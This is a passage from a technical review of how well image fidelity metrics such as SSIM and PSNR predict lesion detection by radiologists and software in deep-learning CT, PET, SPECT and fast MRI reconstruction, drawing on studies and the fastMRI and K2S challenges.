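Because Jensen and colleagues changed the dose and the reconstruction together, their results do not show which one caused the misses. Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, varied them separately. They scanned 44 patients with known liver metastases at the standard dose, about 54% of it and about 36% of it, and reconstructed every scan both iteratively and with a commercial network at its strongest setting. Two radiologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, read the images without knowing the dose or the method. The table shows the share of lesions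 that at least one of them found.

| Lesion size | Reconstruction | Standard dose | 54% of dose | 36% of dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 mm (64 lesions) | Iterative | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| | Neural network | 66% | 45% | 25% |
| Over 5 to 10 mm (169 lesions) | Iterative | 84% | 58% | 48% |
| | Neural network | 84% | 59% | 53% |
| Over 10 to 20 mm (115 lesions) | Iterative | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| | Neural network | 91% | 86% | 87% |

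The network reduced noise by 40% on average, but overall detection did not differ significantly between the two methods at any dose. The network's images at the lowest dose were less noisy than the iterative images at the standard dose, with liver noise of 8.8 HU compared with 11.2 HU. But the radiologists found only 45% of lesions of 10 millimeters or less in those low-dose images, compared with 79% in the standard-dose iterative images.

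This suggests that the lower dose, rather than the network, caused most of the misses that Jensen and colleagues saw in 2022. The odds of detection were 1.11 times as high with the network as with iterative reconstruction (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.49), so a moderate benefit or a small harm is still possible. At the lowest dose, the radiologists found 16 of the smallest lesions with the network and 21 without it, too few to tell whether strong denoising hides them.

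Njølstad and colleagues' comparison between doses is less reliable than their comparison between methods. The extra scans came slightly after the standard-dose scan, when the injected contrast agent had begun to fade and the liver was about 6 HU darker. The comparison may also have favored the standard dose because the radiologist who decided which lesions were real relied on the standard-dose scans, along with earlier and later imaging.

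Several other studies are more favorable. In *Is it possible to use low-dose deep learning reconstruction*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied 154 patients with 305 liver lesions and concluded that a network allowed a 50% dose reduction without loss of diagnostic information, but that a 70% reduction was too much for metastases smaller than 1 centimeter. Njølstad and colleagues agreed about larger lesions but saw small ones disappear at just over half the dose.

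A network might also help at the standard dose. In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, Kanan, Pereira and colleagues (2024) reported that one of two readers detected more metastases with a strong network setting. Njølstad and colleagues describe two other studies. In one, by Caruso and colleagues, readers found 32 of 33 lesions of 5 millimeters or less with a medium-strength network and 26 with iterative reconstruction. In the other, Cao and colleagues found no difference in 25 lesions of up to 10 millimeters. These two studies included so few small lesions that a few extra detections can decide the result.

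Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI-Powered Image Reconstruction Facilitate Lower Radiation Dosing* covers a study of 80 patients that supported a 45% lower dose for finding liver metastases. The low-dose scans used two X-ray energies instead of one, so the reconstruction network may account for only part of the result.

### Other findings in CT and super-resolution

Neural-network reconstruction has helped in some tasks outside the liver. In *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, readers detected faint 1-centimeter lesions in realistic phantoms better with a neural network than with iterative reconstruction or filtered back projection. The researchers suggest that doses as low as 0.5 milligray may be adequate for such lesions if doctors accept uncertainty about smaller features. But they used the same anatomical background in every test, and lesions could be harder to find against a different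 one.

In patients, higher ratings for image quality have not reliably come with better detection of disease. *Deep learning reconstruction enhances image quality in contrast-enhanced CT venography* (2025) reports on three readers who looked for blood clots in deep veins. All three rated the network's images as better overall. Compared with a form of iterative reconstruction, the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.80 for one reader, fell from 0.77 to 0.72 for another and stayed at 0.71 for the third. None of the differences was significant.

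*Performance of Deep Learning Reconstruction for Detection of Early Ischemic Changes* (2026) also found mixed results for early signs of stroke. Three readers' scores moved closer to the reference with deep learning reconstruction, while another reader was markedly biased with both methods. The share of scores within one point of the reference rose from 64% to 67%, but the overall trend was not significant.

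The researchers used the strongest denoising setting and suggest that a medium one might show small lesions better. In the review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Qurashi (2026) also warns that strong settings may suppress subtle findings or create false structures, and notes that evidence on diagnostic accuracy is still limited.

Similarly, sharpening an image with a super-resolution network may or may not make a lesion easier to find. Yu and colleagues list a simulation study, *Impact of deep learning-based image super-resolution on binary signal detection* (2021), among those that showed the limits of fidelity metrics.

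A later study with three human readers was more encouraging. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* found that a detection score based on the readers' confidence averaged 0.84 with a super-resolution network, up from 0.80 with an ordinary network reconstruction. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but the readers marked 244 false lesions in total instead of 332, so the benefit seems to have come mainly from fewer false alarms, which can spare patients further tests.

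### Readers of PET scans

PET researchers can simulate a lower dose realistically by discarding recorded events at random. In *Lung lesion detectability*, Faist, Gnesin and colleagues (2025) did this with scans of 49 patients, keeping between 1% and 30% of the events, and then denoised each version with a neural network. Two readers scored the visibility of each of 141 lung lesions on a four-point scale, and a more experienced reader settled their disagreements.

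Faist and colleagues conclude that detectability was maintained down to 30% of the full dose without denoising and 10% with it. They base this on scores simplified to positive or negative. As the dose was lowered, these scores first differed significantly from the full-dose results at 10% without denoising and at 5% with it.

Two other comparisons weaken the evidence for this benefit. On the original four-point scale, the result reversed, and a significant difference appeared at 5% of the dose with denoising but not until 2% without it. At each dose, Faist and colleagues found no significant difference between the positive-or-negative scores of denoised and undenoised scans.

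Denoising had a clearer effect on the readers' confidence. It kept the share of uncertain scores fairly stable as the dose fell, whereas without it the share rose from 23% at full dose to 43% at 1% of the dose. But at 1% of the dose, the readers called only a third of the lesions positive whether or not the scan was denoised, compared with about two-thirds at full dose. Greater confidence without better detection could be harmful, because a confident doctor may not order the further test that an unsure one might.

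*An AI-Based Solution for Denoising Fast-Acquisition [18F]FDG PET* shows why reader studies need a baseline for ordinary disagreement between readings. The researchers compared denoised scans that took 20 or 30 seconds per section of the body with standard scans that took 70. Readers gave the denoised scans average quality ratings of 3.1 and 3.2, compared with 3.0 for the standard scans. Of the lesions found in the first reading of the standard scans, readers found 70% in the denoised 20-second scans and 68% in the denoised 30-second scans.

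When the readers looked at the standard scan again, they found only 80% of the lesions from the first reading. Much of the apparent loss of nearly a third of the lesions therefore came from differences between readings rather than from the faster scan. The remaining gap of 10 to 12 percentage points could include lesions that the faster scan or the network had hidden.

A network may also help a less expensive type of scanner match a more advanced one. *Deep learning-enhanced digital-BGO versus TOF PET/CT* compares a network-enhanced scanner with one that locates the source of two photons more precisely by using time of flight, the difference in their arrival times. Researchers inserted artificial lesions into the scans of 30 patients, giving three readers a total of 450 chances to find a lesion with each scanner. The readers succeeded 380 times with the network-enhanced scanner and 381 times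 with the other.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 5.2 percentage points worse to 4.8 better, which met the target of no more than 7 points worse. The two scanners also differ in hardware, so the result applies to the whole system rather than the network alone.

### When fidelity and detection improve together

CTLESS, which corrects heart SPECT scans for attenuation without an extra CT scan, improved both fidelity and detection. Attenuation, the loss of photons on their way out of the body, makes parts of a healthy heart look dim, which can resemble a perfusion defect. About 74% of heart SPECT studies worldwide are done without attenuation correction.

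CTLESS uses photons that lost energy by scattering inside the body. These photons carry some information about the surrounding tissue, which a program uses to make a rough attenuation map. A network divides the map into six regions, including the lungs, the bones, and the muscles and organs, and the program assigns each region a known attenuation value. An ordinary reconstruction program then uses the finished map to correct the heart scan.

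Yu and colleagues found that images corrected with CTLESS had better RMSE, SSIM and AUC than uncorrected images. CTLESS met its overall target against CT-based correction, and the two methods performed similarly in men and women and for every size and severity of defect. CTLESS also worked when they trained the network on data from one camera and tested it on data from the other.

The agreement between fidelity and detection makes sense because CTLESS removes an error that looks like disease. The network also estimates only a map, not the final image, and the reconstruction still uses the photons recorded from the heart, so the network probably has less opportunity to erase a defect than a denoiser does.

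Yu and colleagues (2023) describe a study by Yang and colleagues that had a less favorable result. Its network corrected whole-body PET images directly, without first making an attenuation map. The images scored close to images corrected with CT on RMSE, PSNR and SSIM, but some lesions were blurred or missing, and false areas of low uptake appeared. The two studies involved different scans and parts of the body, so they do not prove that making the map first is safer.

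Yu and colleagues also compared CTLESS with a network that estimated the attenuation of every point separately instead of dividing the body into regions. They trained both on data from between 26 and 508 patients. CTLESS had significantly better RMSE and SSIM at every training size and a higher average AUC, so a developer would have chosen CTLESS by any of the three measures.

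## Do fidelity scores agree with radiologists in fast MRI?

In accelerated MRI, fidelity scores tend to match radiologists' judgments when one reconstruction is clearly better than another. They match less well when the reconstructions are similar, and some high-scoring images have contained false vessels or omitted real abnormalities. The strength of the agreement is uncertain because researchers have seldom compared fidelity scores with radiologists' assessments of the same images. Separate studies suggest that moderate acceleration preserves most diagnoses.

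### The 2019 knee challenge

The fastMRI project, run by Facebook AI Research and New York University, began releasing raw k-space data in 2018 so that research groups could test reconstruction networks on the same scans. It then held two public competitions in which radiologists chose the winners.

*Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) describes the first competition, which used 1,594 knee scans. Teams received k-space data at acceleration factors of 4 or 8 and sent back images. The organizers calculated each image's SSIM against the full scan, then sent the four highest-scoring entries in each of three tracks to seven radiologists, who ranked them by overall image quality.

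One track combined the signals from all the receiver coils into a single simulated coil, which makes reconstruction harder. In that track, ranking the finalists by PSNR nearly reversed the radiologists' ranking.

| Team | Average reader rank (1 is best) | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AImsterdam | 1.29 | 0.754 | 32.55 dB |
| JG | 2.57 | 0.750 | 32.48 dB |
| Philips & LUMC | 2.71 | 0.751 | 32.67 dB |
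| Samoyed | 3.43 | 0.751 | 32.76 dB |

The radiologists ranked the entry with the highest PSNR last. Their favorite had the highest SSIM, but all the scores were close. The PSNR scores spanned 0.3 dB, a difference of about 7% in mean squared error.

In the 4x track with several coils, all four finalists had an SSIM of 0.927 or 0.928, and the radiologists did not agree on an order. Three of the seven ranked one entry best, and the other four ranked it worst. Knoll and colleagues count this as a success for SSIM, since the scores were nearly equal for images that readers did not consistently tell apart. In the 8x track, the radiologists had a clear favorite with an SSIM of 0.901, but the entry they ranked third also scored 0.901.

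Comparing the finalists' images with one another could not reveal a loss of detail that they all shared. In one patient, the full scan showed a subtle osteophyte (a bony outgrowth) that was not visible in any finalist's 4x image. In another patient, none of the 8x images showed a torn meniscus well. The networks may not have caused the loss of the osteophyte, because any reconstruction method might have lost it at 4x acceleration.

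### The 2020 brain challenge

For the second challenge, Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) asked six radiologists to rank brain images by how well they showed disease rather than by overall quality. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* covers three tracks: 4x, 8x and a 4x "Transfer" track, in which networks trained on Siemens scans had to reconstruct scans from GE and Philips machines. In each track, the radiologists compared the three entries with the highest SSIM on six cases. The cases included tumors, strokes and changes after surgery.

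| Track | Team | SSIM | Average reader rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 |
| | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
| | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
| 8x | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 |
| | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |
| Transfer | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 |
| | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 |
| | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 |

AIRS Medical had the best SSIM and the best reader ranking in every track. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also received the best ranking, compared with about six expected by chance. These cases are weaker evidence of agreement than 18 independent tests would be, because the same team won every track. In the 4x and 8x tracks, the radiologists reversed the SSIM order of second and third place, but those teams' scores differed by only 0.001 and 0.002.

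The radiologists saw only entries that had already been selected by SSIM. This probably hides much of any correlation between SSIM and their rankings, since it is hard to predict rankings from scores that are all similar. It may also hide cases where SSIM and radiologists would disagree. For example, a team called HungryGrads made the air around the head almost perfectly black, while the reference images had noise there. This lowered its SSIM by about 0.3 without affecting anything a doctor would look at. Ignoring the background would not have put HungryGrads in the final, but it would have put ATB in the Transfer final.

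All five finalist teams also trained their networks with SSIM or a related loss, so the results do not show how well SSIM would rank networks trained in other ways, such as with an adversarial loss.

SSIM was a poor guide to which type of scan was reconstructed worst. At 4x, the AIRS network averaged 0.969 on T1 images taken after a contrast injection and 0.930 on FLAIR images, but Muckley and colleagues judged the FLAIR reconstructions better overall, and the radiologists found artifacts more troublesome in the T1 images. SSIM also gave no clear threshold for clinical use. The best 8x entry scored 0.952, just 0.007 below one of the 4x finalists, but several radiologists said none of the 8x images would be acceptable.

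The radiologists also noticed hallucinations in images with high SSIM. One 4x image contained a false vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. An 8x image showed a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and the edges of a tumor-like mass were blurred. A third image contained a false vessel or fold in the brain's surface. In other cases, a network had made an abnormality look like normal anatomy. Muckley and colleagues give examples but no count, so the rate is unknown.

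The radiologists often disagreed among themselves. Muckley and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every reader gives the same order and 0 when their rankings show no overall agreement. It averaged 0.457 in the 4x track, 0.386 in the 8x track and 0.781 in the Transfer track. These figures describe agreement among radiologists, not between radiologists and SSIM. For six readers, the average rank correlation between any two of them is approximately

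$$\bar{r} = \frac{6W-1}{5}$$

or 0.35, 0.26 and 0.74 in the three tracks. A metric cannot be expected to predict one radiologist's ranking very well if another radiologist cannot. The lower figures came mainly from Neurospin and ATB, whose SSIM scores were nearly equal. When Muckley and colleagues reviewed 4x cases on which readers disagreed, they usually found that all three reconstructions showed the main abnormality about equally well.

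### How rarely researchers make the comparison

In a paper published in August 2026, Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction. They found that 84 recorded a fidelity metric, 57 included human readers, and only 18 had both on the same data. None reported a rank correlation between a fidelity metric and radiologists' diagnostic assessments of deep-learning reconstructions. None used a model observer either, although the database search did not include terms for model observers and could have missed some studies that used them.

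The figure of 18 is a minimum, and the true number is probably higher, because Mai and colleagues took most of their labels from titles, abstracts and database keywords. By that method, 39 of the 57 reader studies appear to have no fidelity metric, which they consider implausible. They also did not measure how consistently different people would assign the labels.

Missing papers could also make the count too low. The reviewers could not obtain 81 of the 1,149 reports they wanted to read in full, and reader studies seem to be more common in paywalled papers. Among the included studies from 2023 to 2026, 52% of those available only through journal subscriptions included a reader study, compared with 15% of the rest.

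Mai and colleagues' review mainly shows that researchers have hardly measured how well fidelity scores agree with radiologists. It found four studies that came close to making the comparison, and only two of those used reconstructions from undersampled k-space. One of the two was the 2020 challenge, from which the review quotes how well radiologists agreed with one another. This evidence does not establish the review's conclusion that scores and radiologists agree only weakly wherever researchers have compared them.

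A study that reports both fidelity scores and reader ratings may still reveal little about how they are related. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans* (2025) calculated SSIM, PSNR and a third metric for 1,224 sets of images, and readers rated 36 sets on a five-point scale. No rating was below 3, and 95% were 4 or higher. These ratings are encouraging about image quality, but they vary too little to show much about whether the metrics can predict them.

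Readers are also scarce in studies of generative networks, which learn to produce realistic images and raise particular concern about false anatomy. Of the 80 studies in the review that used these networks, 39% mentioned hallucinations or unstable output but only 11% had readers. The available data are part of the problem, because none of the 11 public datasets the studies named was assembled for acute stroke or bleeding in the brain. A separate project, fastMRI+, added 7,570 expert markings in 30 categories of brain abnormality to fastMRI scans, but none of the categories is hemorrhage. A developer who tests a network only on such data cannot tell whether it preserves a small bleed.

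### Which metrics follow readers best

Some metrics match radiologists' opinions better than others, but the ranking depends on how the images are degraded. Mason and colleagues compared several metrics with radiologists' scores of diagnostic quality on images with conventional kinds of degradation. According to *Accelerated MRI with Un-trained Neural Networks* (2020), they found that visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of the reference's visible information survives, was often better than PSNR and SSIM, which were among the worst metrics tested.

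Agreement was better in a study of images blurred by movement. *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024) found that every metric that used a reference image correlated strongly with readers' scores across several types of MRI scan, while metrics without a reference correlated less strongly and less consistently. Movement usually affects a large part of the image, so an average over all the pixels should capture it much better than it captures a missing lesion.

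*Correlation of objective image quality metrics with radiologists’ diagnostic confidence* used scans of stroke patients from a small 0.5-tesla scanner, with data discarded afterward to simulate faster scanning. The researchers concluded that the correlation depends on the diagnostic task. Radiologists can still answer a simple question from an image that has changed a good deal, so one SSIM threshold is unlikely to suit every use of the same scan.

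Radiologists may even prefer a reconstruction to its reference. In a 2024 heart MRI challenge, described in *Towards Modality- and Sampling-Universal Learning Strategies for Accelerating Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025), radiologists on average rated reconstructions of side views of the aorta higher than the reference images in both tasks. SSIM cannot reflect such a preference, because any difference from the reference lowers the score, even if it is an improvement.

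Another approach is to train a metric on radiologists' choices. In *Incorporating Radiologist Knowledge Into MRI Quality Metrics for Machine Learning*, Tang, Eisenmenger and colleagues artificially corrupted fastMRI brain images and showed them in pairs to seven radiologists. They collected 19,344 rankings of 2,916 pairs and trained neural networks to predict the rankings. Two of the radiologists also scored some images on a rating scale. Radiologists agreed on 70% of the rankings but only 25% of the scores, partly because the scale offered more possible answers.

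Two of the trained networks predicted the radiologists' rankings 75% and 79% of the time. Radiologists agreed with each other only 61.5% of the time, which makes the networks look better than the experts. A simple model shows why this need not be so. Suppose each radiologist independently picks the more popular image of a pair with probability $p$. Two radiologists then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

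which equals 61.5% when $p$ is 0.74. A network that always predicted the more popular image would therefore match an individual radiologist 74% of the time. Tang and colleagues' networks may simply have learned the preferences that radiologists share.

Such a metric could be a better training target than SSIM if developers want images that radiologists like. But it has two weaknesses as a measure of diagnostic accuracy. It relies on artificial corruptions, and the radiologists compared image quality rather than making diagnoses. A network that replaced a small lesion with sharp, normal-looking tissue might score well.

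### How patients' diagnoses hold up in faster scans

Studies that compare diagnoses from fast and standard scans don't need a fidelity metric. Muckley and colleagues cite a study by Recht and colleagues, which found that knee images from a 4x network reconstruction were interchangeable with standard ones. This finding is compatible with the disappearance of an osteophyte at 4x in the 2019 challenge, because losing an occasional subtle finding barely affects the result of an interchangeability study.

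In *Clinical Evaluation of a 2-Minute Ultrafast Brain MR Protocol* (2024), Lang and colleagues tested a two-minute protocol on emergency and hospital patients. It led to the same main diagnosis as the ten-minute protocol in 65 of 66 cases. The two readers preferred the longer scan for its lower noise and smaller geometric distortions, and the fast scan because it had fewer motion artifacts.

In the remaining case, the one with the possible small infarct, the fast scan used 5 mm slices instead of 4 mm ones. One discrepancy in 66 is a rate of 1.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 8%. The result therefore supports using the fast protocol when a patient cannot lie still for long, but it does not establish how many small infarcts the protocol would miss. Several developers of this kind of protocol work for Siemens, according to the affiliations in Clifford, Conklin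 and colleagues' conference abstract, *Clinical evaluation of an AI-accelerated two-minute multi-shot EPI protocol*.

Two studies of other short protocols measured accuracy in suspected stroke or other brain emergencies. They tested a complete set of fast scans, so their results do not isolate the effect of a reconstruction network.

In *2.5-Minute Fast Brain MRI with Multiple Contrasts in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, three radiologists looked for recent infarcts in 44 patients, 34 of whom had one. Their sensitivities were 94%, 100% and 94% with the fast scan and 94%, 100% and 100% with the routine one. The difference for the third radiologist is two patients. One radiologist also had a lower specificity with the fast scan, 90% instead of 100%, because of one false positive among the ten patients without an infarct.

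*Cost-effectiveness of short-protocol emergency brain MRI after negative non-contrast CT* describes an earlier trial in 60 patients whose CT scans had shown no abnormality. A four-and-a-half-minute MRI protocol had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 100% when judged against a protocol of about fifteen minutes. The researchers called the two equivalent, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 88%. Because the longer MRI was the reference standard, an abnormality that neither protocol showed would not count as a miss.

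Tests of deep-learning scans are also mostly favorable. *Ultrafast Brain MRI at 3 T for MS* tested a 51-second FLAIR scan in 17 people with multiple sclerosis, who had a total of 568 lesions. Lesion detection did not differ significantly from that of a conventional three-dimensional scan viewed in the same plane. Because the lesions came from only 17 people, the result may not hold for patients with a different pattern of disease.

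Mai and colleagues also describe a larger trial by Bash and colleagues at several hospitals, in which lesions were easier to see after a network processed brain scans that took 60% less time. The trial covered one type of scan, and the network enhanced finished images instead of reconstructing them from k-space. Several of the trial's researchers had ties to the company that sells the network.

More recent studies are closer to everyday use, though they rely largely on readers' preferences and confidence. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four readers compared 113 pairs of conventional and deep-learning scans side by side without knowing which was which. They chose the scan they preferred for diagnostic quality, artifacts and the visibility of various tissues. These preferences can show that the faster scans are comfortable to read, but the readers were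 not looking for lesions that an independent test had confirmed.

In *Ultra-Fast Sub-Minute Brain MRI with Deep-Learning-reconstruction for Anesthesia-Free Emergency Imaging in Children*, each scan took at most 47 seconds, and readers mostly had good or excellent confidence in their diagnoses. Acceleration artifacts appeared in 13 of 36 cases, but staff could quickly repeat a spoiled scan. The alternative for a restless child may be a longer scan under anesthesia, so it can be reasonable to accept somewhat lower image quality.

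The acceptable acceleration depends on what the doctor needs to know. Mai and colleagues cite a study by Radmanesh and colleagues in which neuroradiologists assessed brain images at accelerations of up to 100x. The neuroradiologists considered 65 of 69 scans good enough for possible screening at up to 14x, but the limit for a full diagnosis was lower. *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) uses the same distinction. Its instructions let two radiologists label an image "screening-only" if it would reveal a major lesion but not show enough detail to identify it with confidence.

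## Do fidelity scores predict how well software reads the image?

Fidelity scores predict poorly how well software reads a reconstructed image, unless the image is badly distorted. In the CT and nuclear studies, denoising often raised fidelity without improving detection. When software reads the image, fidelity can also fall a long way while the software performs its task almost as well as before. That performance is less likely to hold up for findings that are small or hard to see.

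### The K2S knee challenge

In 2022, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, ran a competition called K2S (Tolpadi, Bharadwaj and colleagues, *K2S Challenge*, 2023). Teams received k-space data from knee scans at 8x acceleration and had to outline three bones and the cartilage on each. The organizers released 300 scans for training and used another 50 for testing. Of the 87 teams that registered, 12 submitted results.

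The organizers ranked teams by a weighted Dice score,

$$\text{Weighted Dice} = \frac{\sum_t \text{Dice}_t/n_t}{\sum_t 1/n_t}$$

where $n_t$ is the number of pixels in tissue $t$. Small tissues count for more, so the score mostly reflects the cartilage. One finalist, NYU-Knee AI, had a Dice score of at least 0.94 for every bone but only 0.76 to 0.80 for cartilage, and its weighted score was 0.795.

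The rules did not mention image quality. The organizers asked the top four teams for the images they had fed into their outlining networks and scored these images against the full scans.

| Team | Weighted Dice | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-nirsh | 0.910 | 19.7 dB | 0.217 |
| UglyBarnacle | 0.903 | 31.5 dB | 0.693 |
| FastMRI-AI | 0.849 | 29.8 dB | 0.681 |
| NYU-Knee AI | 0.795 | 31.3 dB | 0.672 |

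The winner had by far the worst images. K-nirsh ended its reconstruction network's training using only the outlining error, and its images had unusually distinct tissue boundaries but the wrong brightness values. FastMRI-AI skipped reconstruction and outlined the aliased images directly.

Tolpadi and colleagues also checked whether, within each team's results, the knees with better images had better outlines. They calculated 12 correlations, one for each combination of four teams and three fidelity metrics. The largest was 0.284, between NYU-Knee AI's weighted Dice and its normalized RMSE. Since a higher RMSE is worse, this positive correlation would mean that less faithful images had slightly better outlines. But with 50 knees, a correlation at least that large occurs by chance about one time in 20, so finding one among 12 is not surprising.

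A weak relationship could also have gone undetected, because these data cover only the four best entries, whose outlines were all fairly good. If poor images led to poor outlines, the effect would more likely appear among the other eight entries.

Doctors may want a measurement rather than an outline, so Tolpadi and colleagues also compared cartilage thickness and bone shape. The top two teams overestimated average thickness by 0.04 to 0.11 mm, less than half the width of a displayed pixel. Even the Dice score was an imperfect guide to these measurements. FastMRI-AI had the smallest bias for thighbone cartilage despite its lower Dice score, while NYU-Knee AI made the cartilage too thick but was generally the best at preserving the shapes of the shinbone and kneecap.

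The reference outlines came from other neural networks, and radiologists checked the quality of the outlines. K2S therefore tested whether software could get the same outlines from a fast scan as from a full one. Any errors in the full-scan outlines would have counted as correct.

### The same methods with equal training

The K2S teams differed in much more than their images. In *Understanding Benefits and Pitfalls of Current Methods* (2025), Morshuis, Hein and Baumgartner, who had all been on the winning team, compared seven methods using the same basic network design and similar training. The table gives results for four of them on K2S data. These Dice scores are not weighted by tissue size, so they cannot be compared with those from the competition.

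| Method | PSNR at 8x | Dice at 8x | PSNR at 128x | Dice at 128x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reconstruction (gaps filled with zeros) | 35.0 dB | 0.938 | 30.2 dB | 0.901 |
| U-Net trained on squared error | 37.6 dB | 0.938 | 32.8 dB | 0.910 |
| Compressed sensing (no neural network) | 37.5 dB | 0.943 | 29.5 dB | 0.909 |
| K-nirsh's method | 26.0 dB | 0.937 | 25.3 dB | 0.903 |

The Dice score was 0.943 on full scans and stayed above 0.90 for every method, even with less than 1% of the k-space samples. Across individual test images, the rank correlation between PSNR and Dice ranged from 0 to −0.20 depending on the method, and was not statistically significant for any method.

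K-nirsh's method no longer had an advantage, so its earlier win may have come more from the details of its training than from its unusual images. Methods that kept the image consistent with the measured k-space produced the best outlines, and Morshuis and colleagues consider this consistency more important than a high fidelity score. But the differences were small. On a second knee dataset at 16x, the best such method scored 0.843 and the unreconstructed images scored 0.837.

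Morshuis and colleagues trained a separate outlining network on the images from each reconstruction method, so each network could learn to work around that method's artifacts. Software that a hospital already owns would not have been trained on those images.

### Brain tumors and chest X-rays

Wohlrapp and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the diagnostic software had trained only on original images and could not adapt to reconstructed ones. They used brain MRI scans from 501 patients with glioma (a type of brain tumor) and 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. One network outlined the tumors, others classified their type and grade, and another checked the X-rays for 12 kinds of finding.

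The comparison covered three reconstruction networks: a U-Net trained on squared error, an adversarial network, and a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many steps. The table shows how the scores changed from the mildest degradation to the most severe (4x to 16x for MRI, and 100,000 to 3,000 photons for X-ray). On the original images, Dice was 0.72 and the mean AUC was 0.85.

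| Images | Reconstruction | PSNR | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | U-Net | 42.9 → 31.8 dB | Dice 0.72 → 0.67 |
| | Adversarial | 37.7 → 32.3 dB | Dice 0.71 → 0.70 |
| | Diffusion | 40.2 → 34.6 dB | Dice 0.72 → 0.71 |
| Chest X-ray | U-Net | 31.6 → 28.9 dB | AUC 0.84 → 0.83 |
| | Adversarial | 30.2 → 27.4 dB | AUC 0.84 → 0.83 |
| | Diffusion | 30.0 → 26.8 dB | AUC 0.85 → 0.84 |

In their summary, Wohlrapp and colleagues say PSNR fell by over 10 dB for MRI and about 3 dB for X-ray, while Dice varied by at most about 3% and AUC by about 1%. For MRI, this makes the software look a little more robust than it was. Only the U-Net's PSNR fell by more than 10 dB, and its Dice score fell by 7%, whereas the 3% figure matches the average over the three networks. Still, a 7% loss is small compared with the roughly thirteenfold rise in the U-Net's mean squared error.

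PSNR was also a poor way to choose between the networks. On X-rays, the U-Net had the highest PSNR at every photon count and the diffusion model had the lowest, but the diffusion model's mean AUC was always at least as high as the U-Net's.

The results for tumor type and grade are less informative. The AUC for grade was 0.73 on the original scans and between 0.69 and 0.78 on the reconstructions, with no steady decline as acceleration increased. The test set had only about 100 patients, so chance could explain most of this variation, and a real drop of a few points in AUC could go undetected.

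The AUC fell more for findings that were already hard to detect. With the U-Net, the AUC for lung lesions was 0.80 on the original X-rays, 0.79 at the highest photon count and 0.77 at the lowest, while the AUC for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) stayed at 0.91. The AUC for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, fell from 0.77 to 0.74 with the U-Net and the adversarial network but did not change with the diffusion model.

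### Differences between groups of patients

Performance could also worsen in one group of patients while the average stays stable. Wohlrapp and colleagues measured the largest gap between groups in either sensitivity or false-positive rate. If software finds 85% of pneumonias in men and 80% in women, and its false-positive rates differ by less than that, the gap is 0.05.

On the original images, the average gap was 0.05 by sex, 0.07 by race and 0.17 by age. At the middle level of degradation, the median effect of reconstruction across all tasks and networks was to raise bias by 24% for sex and 3% for race, and to lower it by 2% for age. A 24% increase in a gap of 0.05 is only about one percentage point, but for some findings the change was about five points, which could affect many people in a large screening program.

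Some of the increase by sex may be an artifact of the measure. The measure ignores which group does better, so when a gap is close to zero, random changes are more likely to widen it than to narrow it. But chance probably does not explain the whole increase. Of 36 combinations of X-ray finding and network, eight changed significantly by sex, all for the worse. By age, 12 changed significantly, eight of them for the better. No change by race was significant at first, but some racial groups were very small, and a few changes became significant when the researchers merged those groups. There were no significant changes on MRI.

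Wohlrapp and colleagues then gave the reconstruction networks further training to reduce the gaps. Showing the networks every group equally often cut the median increase by sex from 24% to 11%, and adding a penalty for the gap cut it to 8%. They still recommend correcting the diagnostic software first, because most of the bias was there before reconstruction.

### Close PSNR scores and detection

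Ju, He and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model-Guided Deep Unrolling Enables Personalized, Fast MRI*, found that a higher PSNR did not always mean better detection by software that looks for abnormalities of any kind. On T1 brain scans at 4x, the reconstruction network SwinMR had a higher PSNR than another network, Reflow (36.9 dB against 35.9 dB), but the detector's AUC was lower with SwinMR (0.718 against 0.741).

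This example involves one pair of methods with similar scores. The researchers' own system, PASS, ranked first on both PSNR, by at least 6.8 dB, and AUC. PASS had an advantage in the detection test because it uses an abnormality detector to decide which k-space samples to collect and which regions to emphasize, and the researchers scored the images with the same kind of detector.

A separate classifier identified masses with an accuracy of 0.833 on PASS images and 0.761 on the full scans. The PASS images were made from only part of the data in those scans, so they could not contain more information about the patient. Either they presented the information in a form that suited the classifier better, or the difference was due to chance.

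Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Auditing Residual Drifting for Pathology-Preserving Accelerated Knee MRI*, counted how often reconstruction changed a classifier's prediction from its prediction on the full scan. At 4x acceleration, the method with the highest PSNR (34.4 dB) changed the most meniscus predictions, 11.2%. Filling in the missing scan data with zeros gave a PSNR of only 28.6 dB but changed 6.1%. For cartilage, the highest-PSNR method changed fewer predictions than zero-filling, 9.2% compared with 12.2%.

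These percentages match counts of 11 and 6 out of 98 scans for the meniscus, so the difference may be just five patients. The classifier could also have been wrong about the full scan, so a changed answer is not necessarily wrong. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier was weak for cartilage and that no radiologists read the images.

### Why large findings survive and small ones may not

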